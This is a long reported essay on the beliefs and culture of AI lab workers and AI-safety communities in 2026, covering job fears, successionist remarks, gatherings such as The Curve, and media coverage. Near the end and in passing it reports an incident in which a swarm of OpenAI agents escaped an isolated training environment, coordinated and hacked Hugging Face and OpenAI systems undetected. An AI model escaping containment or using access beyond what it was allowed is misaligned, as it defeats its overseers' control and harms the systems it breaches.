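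AI's progress is uneven even inside a lab. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users. The overall rate had doubled from 23 per cent in March, which helps explain why people who follow these figures are worried about a teenager's prospects.

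Economists are more divided. Anton Korinek, who works at the University of Virginia and with Anthropic, told Sun that no job is safe in the long run if AI outperforms people at everything. David Autor of MIT expects new industries to appear, as they have before. Even if Autor is right, the researchers may have no good advice to give, because a 17-year-old who trains for the wrong job can't wait 20 years for new industries to appear.

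### "Somebody will build it"

Sun told 80,000 Hours that it is not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10 per cent. She said she probably wouldn't build something she thought carried that risk, so she asks them why they do. The more common answer is that AI will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from work they dislike, and that these benefits justify the risk.

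Others say that rival companies would build the technology anyway, as Anthropic's staff had told Roose. Sun calls this "techno-determinism". The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, put it more strongly in a blog post, writing that people can only choose whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it.

This argument doesn't fit well with the researchers' pay. Sun mentions offers of $100 million to lure people from one lab to another. Suppose a lab could get its second choice for $5 million and pays $100 million for its first. It must think the first is worth at least $95 million more, so that person can hardly claim that anyone else would have done the job just as well. They could slow a lab down by leaving. They might still be right that someone would build the technology eventually, but a delay would be valuable if governments or safety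 researchers used the time.

In a November 2026 essay that Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described steps the company had taken on its own to slow down, including a delay of at least six weeks before it began training its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Their estimate supports the employees who say Anthropic can't stop the race by leaving it, but it doesn't support Mechanize, because a treaty or a law could bind all the companies at once.

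### The permanent underclass

Americans began using the word "underclass" in the 1960s for factory workers whom automation had left behind. The newer term "permanent underclass" means everyone who fails to get rich before AI and robots can do all human work. Wages would then disappear, the owners of capital would rent machines, and everyone else would live on welfare with no way to improve their position. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who had dropped out of Stanford, told Sun that his peers saw this year as a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

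Sun doesn't believe the theory, which she calls a meme and an edgy joke, and says most people in Silicon Valley don't literally believe it either. She wrote about it because many young workers had told her they were trying to get a job at an AI lab to avoid being trapped in the underclass. A friend of hers doing a doctorate at Berkeley said that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at the labs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would help. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people feel there won't be many more opportunities to make money, so they take these jobs even if they find the work distasteful.

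People who reason this way want shares as well as a salary, because shares would keep their value after wages collapsed. When Sun did her interviews, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, and most people could not easily own part of either without working there. That partly changed when Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Anyone with some savings can now buy its stock, though few outsiders could afford as much as an early employee was given.

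"Permanent" is the weakest part of the idea. It assumes that a country where most adults had lost their income would keep letting a few shareholders own nearly everything, even though the unemployed could still vote. In April 2026 OpenAI itself proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Amodei's version of the worry is harder to dismiss. He argues that democracy depends on ordinary people's economic leverage, so they might find it harder to vote themselves a share once nobody needed their work.

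Some lab employees are trying to help other people. Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars to charities, including many that try to prevent an AI catastrophe. On 25 February several dozen AI employees and campaigners met in a converted San Francisco warehouse, where the pollster David Shor was raising money to persuade Democrats to campaign on job losses. When Sun's essay spread on Instagram, one of the most common replies was that America already has an underclass and the tech workers had only just noticed.

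### People who don't mind if AI takes over

Some of the remarks that most disturbed Sun were about who should be in charge. At a conference workshop, a man told her that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans, but he was worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By "monkeys" he meant humans, and he thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than we do.

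On a walk, someone she describes as very influential suggested that people without jobs might live happily in virtual-reality headsets. When she asked whether anyone would want that, he said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year.

Sun calls both attitudes "successionist-lite", but they are different. The first man preferred AI rule. The second may only have found it more interesting, without wanting it to happen. His indifference would matter if he were deciding how much money to spend on keeping AI under human control, but Sun doesn't say what either man does.

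She says that only a small minority hold such views, and she doesn't think they are common inside the labs. By December 2026 people were arguing about the question openly. Mowshowitz reported that many had declared themselves against "handoverism", meaning giving the future to AIs, and he praised an OpenAI post on the subject. He also warned of strong pressure towards a handover even if most people opposed it. If he is right, having a workable plan to prevent a handover may matter more than how many people want AI to rule.

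### Whose beliefs decide?

Sun studies these opinions because so few people can build frontier AI that, in her view, their "personal-idiosyncratic belief systems" can determine what gets built and who can buy it. She gave three examples to 80,000 Hours.

The first example is the internet. Vint Cerf and other engineers, funded by the Defense Department's research agency, thought that networks in different countries and institutions should be able to communicate. They designed the open protocols, or shared rules for exchanging data, that computers still use. But the agency wanted to link different networks regardless of the engineers' beliefs, and no competitor was forcing them to find paying customers. The example shows what builders' beliefs can do when there is little commercial pressure, but AI companies now face more of it.

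DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, is a better example of an investment that seems to have depended on belief. In about 2010 venture capitalists wouldn't fund scientists who wanted to build superintelligence and had no product or business plan. Sun, who has been reading Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, says the company was running out of money until Luke Nosek of Founders Fund backed it with millions of dollars, because he thought such a machine was possible and would be wonderful. She is more sceptical about the promises on ethics and military use that Google made when it bought DeepMind, which she gives as an example of companies saying what researchers want to hear.

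Her third example is Anthropic, which refuses to sell to Chinese companies or to let customers use its models for mass surveillance. Sun attributes both refusals to Amodei's convictions, since the company could make money from both. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China either, so the refusal to sell to Chinese companies is weaker evidence of his convictions. Sun also says that Anthropic can act on its principles because it makes the best products for businesses. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the time of her essay.

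The rival explanation is that competition and money determine nearly everything, and the builders' beliefs mostly help them feel better about it. One way to test this is to look for differences between companies under similar pressure. Sun's essay allows such a comparison because it contains some of the most detailed recent reporting from inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

In 2021 Sam Altman wrote that AI would shift power from workers to the owners of capital, and proposed heavy taxes on land and companies. Several of Sun's sources said that after the lobbyist Chris Lehane joined OpenAI in 2024, he and his team gave low priority to research that might look bad for the company. This research included studies of AI's environmental effects, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, and how the chatbot influences people's career decisions. An employee said Lehane didn't want to release anything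 about a problem until the company had a solution. Lehane told Sun he wanted research that would inform policy, which he described as "applied physics, not theoretical physics".

Anthropic's researchers seemed less afraid of publishing bad news. They reported that junior engineers who relied on AI coding tools understood their own work less well and didn't finish much faster. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that supported Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who had introduced an AI safety bill. A political committee funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $2 million on advertisements against him.

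So belief probably does make a difference, though other explanations are possible. For example, OpenAI depends more on the general public and may have more to lose by alarming it. On the largest question, both companies chose to build systems that could replace most workers. Neither had promised to fight for the redistribution its leaders said would be necessary. When Sun asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether the company's new institute would lobby for it, he said that advocacy came at the end of "a very, very long chain of work".

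Many of Anthropic's staff seemed uneasy about this. They told Sun that a good future was possible, but often sounded unsure whether it was likely or whether they were bringing it about. Engineers worked 80 hours a week, set several AI agents to work overnight, and talked about a world without jobs. Amodei had written that it might be feasible to keep paying employees long after they stopped being economically useful, and that Anthropic was considering what to do about its own staff.

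### "Doomer" and the choice of a job

Sun thinks culture affects AI mainly by influencing where talented people work. She has said that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. In *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain, she explained that accelerationists, including venture capitalists, had come to use the word against people who wanted to pause or restrict AI, with much the same meaning as "woke". Ambitious young people could look daring by joining Mechanize, or Cluely, a start-up with the slogan "Cheat on everything". Sun calls this "vice signalling" and worries that it discourages impressionable people from more careful work.

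The insult has much less force inside the labs, where plenty of people are doomers themselves. Technical safety research is well funded, and some of the field's most admired scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, support it. Sun is more concerned about independent policy work and journalism. People in those jobs may be mocked for believing in extinction risk, and they don't have a lab salary to make up for it. Colleagues may also suspect them of working for effective altruists or for Anthropic.

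The Guardian visited a building in Berkeley where safety researchers work and called them "doomers" in its headline, *The office block where AI 'doomers' gather to predict the apocalypse*. People at independent organisations like those based there can openly give warnings that Sun's sources give only in private, though some of them need the companies' cooperation to study the newest models. Researchers who leave these organisations for a lab are no longer free to talk.

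It is hard to separate the effect of status from the effect of pay, because the jobs Sun worries about have less of both. The Berkeley doctoral students might have left for the labs even if nobody had joked about an underclass, because the labs offered very high pay and far more computing power than a university. Sun accepts that money explains some of this, but thinks the scale of the movement needs another explanation. A better test would be to see which offer people chose when both paid equally well but only one included shares in an AI company.

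People who give up money provide better evidence of their motives. One man told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary. Greed can't explain that choice, so belief must have played a part. But his case doesn't show how many people choose as he did, and he moved away from big companies because of his belief, while others move towards them because they fear an underclass.

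Moods like these also change quickly. In a Galaxy Brain episode released in February, Sun said that classic doomerism had waned, partly because AI had advanced more slowly and less dramatically than some doomers expected. By November, Mowshowitz was writing that capabilities were improving "scary fast" and that more and more people had noticed.

### What a reader has to take on trust

Readers can't check what the researchers told Sun about the 17-year-old. She hasn't said how many she asked, and she chose them herself, including friends. The answer she quotes seems to combine several people's replies. Qureshi's summary of the interview, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), says that almost every researcher "said the same thing" and then presents that answer as a quotation, which could easily lead readers to think that dozens of people gave the same three sentences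 word for word.

The Times essay is easier to trust because it names many of its sources and includes Lehane's reply to the criticism of him. Readers could also partly check its account of the shelved studies by seeing whether OpenAI ever publishes research on those subjects, but they have no way to check the monkeys remark.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, suggested that some of this was just tech bros being ironic. Sun agreed that there was exaggeration, but said she pays attention to jokes because people use them to say things that would otherwise be taboo. She looks for evidence that the jokes affect what people do. That is easier with talk of the underclass than with the man on the walk, because she can ask people why they changed jobs. Even then, someone who says "I have to escape the permanent underclass" may be joking about having been offered a lot of money.

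Sun has also tried to work out whether the companies' leaders mean what they say. Altman and Amodei both talked less about mass unemployment as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Sun told Truex that this showed they had been sincere, because they stopped when the warnings became bad for business. But she told 80,000 Hours that the labs' early messages were aimed at investors and recruits, so the warnings could have been marketing that the leaders dropped when their audience changed. The change of tone therefore doesn't prove they were sincere, though Sun may be right about Amodei, since she heard the same fears in private.

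Sun depends on the goodwill of the people she describes. Many of her friends work in tech, and she thinks her years at Substack gave her a more nuanced view of what it is like to build a product and be shouted at for it. She may be slow to publish something that would end her invitations. Sources can also use her. Some people at labs and investment firms told her they wanted her to write about job losses because they couldn't speak up themselves. Their motive makes them helpful, but it also means she hears more from people who want the public to be alarmed.

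Not everyone relaxes around her. At the start of a rationalist AI conference in Berkeley in 2026, the organisers warned the audience that journalists were present and showed a picture of her press badge on the screen. She had agreed to the conference's rules and says everyone was nice to her afterwards.

Her main safeguard is to interview people from every side, including economists and officials with no stake in the labs. If independent experts share a company's fear, she is less inclined to dismiss it as hype. She also reports from elsewhere, and in *Why does everyone hate data centers?* she told Silver (2026) about the ten days she had just spent in Wisconsin and Michigan. She sometimes asks Claude whether each group in a draft would consider it fair. This might catch a careless description, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the groups she writes about. A draft that every group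 considers fair can also leave out something they would all prefer to keep quiet.

On her website, Sun says she belongs to no camp and values working without outside editorial oversight. That applies to her newsletter, since newspapers and magazines have editors. Her listed backers are Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation; Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen; a group called (m)otherboard; and her paying subscribers. No AI company is on the list. She has older ties to tech money through a house of Thiel Fellows (young people whom Peter Thiel pays to skip university), who introduced her to her first funders. Dahl says Sun's newsletter is aimed more at insiders than her magazine and newspaper articles are, so some of her subscribers are probably people she writes about.

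## Parties, boot camps and conferences, 2026

Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers one at a time and did not name them. Other writers went to gatherings in 2026, where they could count the people there, watch how they treated one another and sometimes name them. Some events were open to anyone and others were invitation-only, which affected who attended and what writers could publish.

| Gathering | Place | Numbers | Who came | How the writer got in |
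|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race, a Saturday in March | Outside Anthropic's office, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | AI safety campaigners, mostly men and nearly all white | Open to anyone |
| Plz Don't Kill Us, July | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Nearly 60 residents | People who make short online videos | Visited openly, wearing a home-made press badge |
| "Torture potluck", a Saturday in July | Lighthaven | Not reported | Boot camp residents and other guests | One reporter was already visiting the boot camp |
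| Meeting for people afraid of AI, a Monday in September | Lighthaven | 500 announced, about 70 present | Mostly people who use or work on AI | Came with a friend |
| Picnic, reported in October | A park beside San Francisco Bay | A couple of dozen | Staff of tech companies and nonprofits, and activists | Public event listing |
| The Curve, 2–4 October | Lighthaven | A few hundred | AI researchers and executives, politicians, campaigners, funders, journalists | By invitation |

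### A protest and a picnic

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with the March protest and argues that people who fear extinction need allies among ordinary voters. Its writer found the crowd earnest and the placards obscure. One placard demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke that depends on remembering how OpenAI's board explained its dismissal of Sam Altman. Some coverage used an AI-generated picture of a dense crowd with a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", though the real crowd would have fitted into a couple of train carriages. Holly Elmore and Nate Soares of MIRI gave speeches.

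Protests are popular in San Francisco and AI companies are increasingly unpopular there, so the low turnout suggests that few people will march to demand that each company pause if all the others do. The turnout doesn't show that a march about jobs would have drawn more people, because the writer had no such march for comparison. A 2025 poll cited in the essay is more helpful, because every demographic group in it ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes up everyone's worries may end up with laws that leave extinction out. If he is right, the organisers of this march could lose more than they gain by drawing a bigger crowd.

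Transformer has a stake in the argument because its publisher runs the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists and funds them to work at major newsrooms. Transformer disclosed this in a later article, *Plz Don't Kill Us*, which listed the fellowship among the attempts by people worried about AI to inform the public. The essay accordingly reads as advice to a movement from someone who wants it to succeed.

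Marketplace, a public-radio business programme, has no such tie, and everyone it quoted at the October picnic gave their name. The organiser, Dony Christie, had picked a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that employees of the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. The guests agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about nearly everything else. Skye Gunasekaran, who studies how AI agents work together, called safety an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

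Callender also said that he now steps onto crossings while cars are still coming. He accepts a one in 100 million chance of being hit to save about ten seconds, which he thinks wouldn't be worth it if he had much longer to live. His arithmetic is sound if being hit means dying, since that risk shortens life by an average of ten seconds for someone with about 32 years left. Someone who expects 50 more years would lose 16 seconds on average, more than crossing early saves, while someone who expects ten would lose only three. This is a vivid example of a forecast changing how someone lives, but the reporter only heard about the habit, which an ethnographer would want to observe, and plenty of people cross early just because they are impatient.

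### A month of videos at Lighthaven

Aella, a writer and sex researcher, and Ronny Fernandez, who used to manage Lighthaven, organised the boot camp. MIRI paid part of the cost. Residents lived at the boot camp free for July, but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 p.m. every day or leave. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* reports that each resident also received $2,000.

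AI safety groups had a practical reason to try this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one group's YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. A rival programme, the Frame Fellowship, claimed more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That averages about 27,000 views each, but the average means little because views are so uneven. One video by a Plz Don't Kill Us resident got more than 6 million views, nearly as many as Frame's whole output, while most residents had no hit. That video rebutted exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use, a complaint made against AI companies, and was not about extinction.

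The organisers insisted that nobody had to mention AI. Fernandez told Transformer that a fellowship becomes an "indoctrination camp" by accident unless its organisers try very hard to prevent that, and said he would encourage videos disputing the danger of AI. The reporter watched hundreds of the residents' videos and saw none that did this. This is the article's best finding, because the videos are public and anyone can look for a counterexample. Sixty people posting daily for a month would produce about 1,800 videos, so a few counterexamples may exist.

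It's harder to say why the residents agreed. They may have agreed before they arrived, since people who thought AI harmless were unlikely to apply to a program called Plz Don't Kill Us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other visiting experts may also have convinced some of them. Fernandez himself raised a third possibility, that residents who thought he or Aella was cool would have an incentive to agree with them. Comparing what the residents posted before July with what they post a year later, when they no longer live with their hosts, could tell us more.

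The reporter asked at least a dozen residents about the camp, and all said they were having an unusually good time. The reporter enjoyed it too, but asked how the camp would handle misconduct, since the organisers had advertised that they had no human resources department. Fernandez said he had written a conduct policy that forbade new romantic relationships with residents, and mentioned an unnamed person responsible for community health. He declined to share the policy, and his answer is less reassuring than the residents' good mood, given the investigations of 2023.

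Gazetteer SF's reporter was more hostile, calling the camp a "content farm" before it had opened and applying for a place in order to see inside. The article also said the inn hosting the camp appeared to have closed permanently in 2024. The inn may have closed, but Lighthaven, on the same site, had continued to host conferences. Mistakes like this annoy regular visitors. Kasten's *Every Bay Area “Walled Compound”* describes the place as the target of conspiracy theories by journalists who are bad at checking facts.

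### Choosing the strangest party

Transformer's reporter returned to Lighthaven on a Saturday evening and found a "torture potluck", where guests brought unpleasant experiences to share. The reporter tried a chocolate truffle with too much cayenne pepper, ate an Oreo after taking a chemical that blocks sweetness, and accepted small electric shocks from two people. Shortly before midnight, guests queued for waterboarding. Nobody was hurt, and the waterboarding ended when the distilled water ran out.

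Dove (2026), *I Went to a ‘Torture Party’ With Polyamorous Bay Area Rationalists*, which VICE published in August, almost certainly describes the same party. In a newsletter introducing the article, VICE quotes Dove as writing that Fernandez and Aella organised the event. Fernandez told Transformer that the organisers found out about the waterboarding only afterwards. Both statements could be true, because guests chose what to bring to the potluck, and the two who brought waterboarding weren't boot camp residents.

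The headline is more doubtful, because a VICE reader would picture a party of established community members. Many of the people living at Lighthaven that month were video makers who had arrived a few weeks earlier, and Transformer counted only a handful of rationalists and people close to effective altruism among them.

In the newsletter, VICE's editor praised the report for containing at least half a dozen sentences that readers would need to read three times. The magazine had covered similar events before. *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* described a San Francisco party for the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land, and *Pregaming Annihilation* presented a "Will Trump nuke Iran?" party as a guide to the internet in this century.

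Editors looking for strange events will probably find some in any community that holds enough of them. If one party in 200 is strange enough for VICE, a community that holds 20 parties a year has about a 10 per cent chance of providing a story, and one that holds 500 has about a 92 per cent chance, even if the typical party is equally ordinary in both. The Bay Area has a lot of parties and a lot of people willing to write about them, so an article about a very odd one is roughly what readers should expect whether or not the culture as a whole is odd.

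A striking event is better evidence when a reporter can connect it with the group's usual behaviour, as Transformer could with the long queue for waterboarding. The boot camp's application form had included a question about sex with a cow, which the organisers kept partly to put off people who would be shocked by the other residents. Icebreakers asked people about their sex lives. Together these facts show that the organisers were selecting people who enjoy breaking taboos. They show much less about AI safety researchers. According to Fernandez, many people who worry about extinction had begged the organisers to remove the cow question.

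VICE put waterboarding in its headline, but it also reported that guests discussed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree by treaty to regulate the pace of AI development, and humanity reaches artificial general intelligence by 2040. The plan is more useful for understanding the community's politics, because readers can compare it with what campaigners ask of governments.

### A series about bad vibes

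In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) describes going to Lighthaven in September because other plans fell through. A friend had suggested going for "anthropology", their code word for doing something disturbing. The Oakland Review of Books published the piece in a series it introduced, with an apology, as stories about "the bad vibes in the tech industry".

*I went to the 'existential hope' gala and left hungry* (Jewell, 2026), from the same series, describes a start-up incubator's gala. Jewell got in through a friend because an event planner needed to fill seats. The subtitle mentions the former partner of Curtis Yarvin, a well-known neoreactionary writer. Thornton and Jewell both write as if they don't need another invitation, which leaves them free to be rude. But because the series is about bad vibes, a writer who had a pleasant, uneventful evening would have had little to contribute.

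The most informative part of *Public hands* is a head count. The moderator kept telling the audience that 500 people were present. Thornton counted about 70, and later about 30. A participant who supported the cause might not have counted, and the figure of 500 could have ended up in a report of a growing movement.

Much of the rest is interpretation. Thornton thought the panellists talked about AI like fond parents of a naughty toddler. One researcher had investigated that summer's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI system, and Thornton thought the researcher sounded secretly delighted by it. If investigators do feel affection for systems that misbehave, that might affect how severely they judge them. Thornton mentions growing up in a cult with four fathers, which may make someone more likely to notice such affection or to imagine it. A recording of the panel would help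 readers check these impressions.

The moderator asked anyone sceptical of extinction risk to raise a hand. Thornton's friend did, and Thornton copied him to blend in. A panellist then led those who had raised their hands to a separate room, which Thornton describes as removing people who might complicate the plot. It could also have been an attempt to give them a proper argument.

### The Curve in 2025 and 2026

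Every autumn since 2024, The Curve has brought together people who disagree about AI. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank, organises it. The institute's event page lists speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a former White House adviser and a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. The page also quotes Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who called The Curve an event "where history was happening".

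Eli Pariser and Zvi Mowshowitz each described the conference in both 2025 and 2026. Pariser wrote *The Filter Bubble*, about how websites personalise what people see, and co-directs a nonprofit concerned with online communities. The organisers published both of his accounts, *What I Saw Around The Curve* in 2025 and *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*. Mowshowitz has argued for years that AI will probably kill everyone, and he hosted one of the debates in 2026.

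| Pariser's account | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | About 350 | "A few hundred" |
| Age | Average in the mid-30s | Median around 30 among lab staff and researchers |
| Mood | "Slightly doomy" | Fear and dread "bordering on panic" |
| AI that builds better AI with little human help | Possibly a few years away, possibly much longer | May begin in earnest within three to six months |
| Reporting | Some sessions on the record | Much of the conference under the Chatham House Rule |

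The conference doesn't seem to have grown much. The age figures aren't comparable, because one covers everybody and the other only the technical guests. But the mix of people changed. Mowshowitz says the first conference set worriers against accelerationists, while the second brought San Francisco together with Washington. By the third, he thought, the organisers were inviting more senior people, some of whom understood less about AI.

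Mowshowitz and Pariser disagreed about the mood. Pariser found people friendly on the surface but frightened underneath, while Mowshowitz found them "in good spirits" and hopeful because they were frightened. In *Bending the Curve*, his account of the 2025 conference, Mowshowitz had called the situation grim, with the government denying the danger and the labs racing ahead. A year later, after the Hugging Face breach and other alarming events, the people he had been trying to warn were finally frightened. Both men probably saw the same fear, though Mowshowitz, unlike Pariser, took it as the first good news in some time.

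Their expectations also affected what they admired in 2025. Pariser thought the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued compellingly in a debate that intelligence alone wouldn't let an AI take over the world, because the world is too chaotic. Mowshowitz missed the debate but had expected it to be very funny and one-sided. Both heard Jack Clark of Anthropic compare advanced AI to monsters in a child's bedroom that are still there when the light goes on. Mowshowitz called it a great talk. Pariser liked Clark but compared his company to someone who worries about climate change and therefore starts Shell to compete with Exxon.

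The clearest evidence on timelines comes from Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, a speaker whom Pariser named in both years. In 2025 she suggested that AI might permanently remain "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. In 2026 she thought that even jagged AI could be enormously powerful, and that a minimal form of superintelligence might arrive in five to ten years. Many guests expected it sooner. One panel began with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code early in 2027 and set the research agenda by the end of that year. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this scenario.

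This reversed a trend from 2025, when Mowshowitz noted that many people with aggressive forecasts had lengthened them during the year. The 2025 guests' median guess for a Nobel-worthy discovery by AI was about 2032, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 2026. The guests also expected AI to write 90 per cent of all code by about 2028. Mowshowitz puts the share at about half and thinks it will reach 90 per cent in 2026 or 2027. The guests were too cautious in at least one important prediction, which is a reason to take their new forecasts seriously, though it doesn't show that those forecasts are right.

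Guests also stuck pins in a board to rate AI's importance on a "technological Richter scale", where electricity and the internet are in the high 8s, fire and agriculture are 9s, and the rise of the human species is a 10. The 2025 board had one pin at 8, but the person who set it up later said it was an example and that no guest had rated AI that low. In 2026 at least five pins were in the high 8s and the average had fallen by 0.23, which Mowshowitz called backsliding.

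The fall is a poor measure of changing opinion, though it seems to contradict Pariser's panic. An AI counted the pins, and Mowshowitz had to correct the result because it had probably included spares. Different people also attended each year. If 50 guests average 9.6 and ten newcomers choose 8.5, the average falls to about 9.4 without anyone changing their mind. In another poll at the 2026 conference, most guests expected an AI to train a better successor on its own within two years.

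### What guests could repeat

In 2025 the organisers applied the Chatham House Rule only to some sessions, such as those on White House policy and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. In 2026 it was the default for the whole conference. Mowshowitz said AI had become too serious in both Washington and San Francisco for looser rules. He asked Opus 5.5, an AI model he calls his editor, to check that his post followed the rule.

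The rule let Pariser publish things employees could hardly have said under their own names. A friend at a major lab had heard a rival's plan for keeping AI under control and thought it was basically the same as his own company's. He said every lab had a plan for the next 14 months, but "nobody has a reasonable plan after that". The head of one lab had become much more worried about losing control of its systems since the Hugging Face breach. An influential lab employee compared the moment to December 2019, just before the pandemic.

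Readers can't check these remarks. They don't know which company lacks a plan, so they can't ask it, and they can't find out whether the lab leader has told Congress something more reassuring. If the pandemic comparison turns out to be wrong, nobody outside the conference will know whose judgement to trust less. Pariser and Mowshowitz may also have talked to the same few people, so Mowshowitz's claim that the labs are terrified they can't keep even current AI aligned at this speed may not independently confirm what Pariser heard.

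The looser terms of 2025 allowed Pariser to print an exchange in which an audience member asked Clark why he was building these monsters if he was so afraid. Clark replied that Anthropic hoped to learn about the dangers at the frontier and reveal them so that governments would regulate. Readers can compare that answer with what Anthropic has done since. Josh Achiam of OpenAI went further and posted a recording of his talk, *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*. Readers can therefore judge for themselves Mowshowitz's earlier complaint that the talk relied on an unstated assumption that AI would stop improving before it caused the worst problems.

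The change probably improved the conversation but made the reporting worse. It also illustrates Laura Nader's point about studying powerful people, who can set the terms on which others observe them. A visitor like Sam Frank could quote AI researchers freely when hardly anyone outside the community cared what they thought. Now that their opinions may affect national policy, public accounts of similar conversations leave out the speakers' names.

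Lab employees aren't free to say everything even under the rule. Mowshowitz skipped the forecasting sessions in 2026 partly because people who knew more than he did couldn't share what they knew.

Writers who attend an invitation-only event have reason to be tactful, because they may not be invited back if they break the rule. The organisers' newsletter collected compliments from guests in *Reflections on The Curve*, one of whom called the conference "easily the highlight of my year". Pariser's remark about Shell shows that the organisers would publish sharp criticism of a company whose co-founder spoke at their event. He criticised the conference itself much more mildly, but he may have enjoyed it, and he warned readers that he had seen only a small part of it.

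### Alexander's house parties

Scott Alexander's "Bay Area House Party" stories have no such restrictions because their guests are fictional. In each story, an unnamed visitor, addressed as "you", reluctantly goes to a party and meets people with terrible business plans. By 2026 he had published ten of them on Astral Codex Ten.

The newest, *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, includes a man who has learned to talk like a chatbot and now has dates almost every night. An effective altruist takes children to see solar eclipses. She reasons that good things matter less if somebody in the universe already has plenty of them, and that aliens may well have art and medicine, but eclipses like ours need a rare coincidence in the apparent sizes of a sun and moon. Alexander exaggerates how far people follow such arguments and compresses a year of odd conversations into one evening. Not every guest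 at Katja Grace's dinner was like these characters.

The stories are still useful to an observer because their jokes depend on habits that readers recognise, such as asking each other what they are working on, treating an ethical objection as an engineering problem, and sometimes confusing a spiritual group with an investment firm. One guest in *Foothills* has mistaken Leverage Research for a hedge fund, and "you" have to tell him that it was a self-help cult. Alexander doesn't explain the joke, which suggests that his readers know the history and that at least some of them have accepted a description that was bitterly controversial in 2021. It doesn't show how many members would use the word "cult" seriously.

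Read in order, the stories also show what seemed topical at the time. A guest in *Even More Bay Area House Party* wears a T-shirt from FTX's risk management department. In *Another Bay Area House Party*, people in OpenAI shirts form an "AI Circle", which every party must have, along with an "Effective Altruism Nexus" and an "Urbanist Coven". In *Foothills*, AI affects the whole party. Guests must leave their phones in a metal-lined box, and a sign on the door says there are no answers to AI tests inside. At the end, someone casually says into a phone that one guest has some, and the lights go out and the screaming starts. The joke is probably about the Hugging Face breach. It also fits Pariser's description of that autumn's mood as cheerful on the surface with dread just underneath.

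Alexander has also written about reporters, with less detachment, because one of them once planned to print his name. In his story *Sources Say Bay Area House Party*, single men claim to know Curtis Yarvin so that women journalists will go out with them in the hope of an article. Yarvin never comes, so the men pool their money to hire someone named Ramchandra to impersonate him, and the journalists take notes. Nobody has reported such a scheme, and the story is unfair to reporters who spend months checking what they are told. But Alexander's complaint about demand is reasonable. If editors keep paying for stories about a certain kind of party, someone will eventually hold one for them, and the reporter who attends will have no easy way of knowing it was staged.

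## The culture as a political issue, autumn 2026

The fear that Eli Pariser noticed at The Curve had already spread well beyond the conference. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment that should have isolated them, found ways to coordinate, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's infrastructure. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 100 million views within a day. Two weeks later, a memo accusing effective altruists of putting shrimp before families was circulating in the White House.

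### Was the resignation a campaign?

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* contains material that both Coxon's supporters and his critics can use. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and after university he joined a circle of London rationalists who wanted to remake the British government. He then worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model gains most of its ability. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and AI safety people for advice. Those people quickly spread his statement, and some of their organisations have funders with ties to effective altruism.

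The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought this was planned. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called Coxon a long-time doomer who had entered the industry and then chosen when to speak, with a practised network behind him. He accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere.

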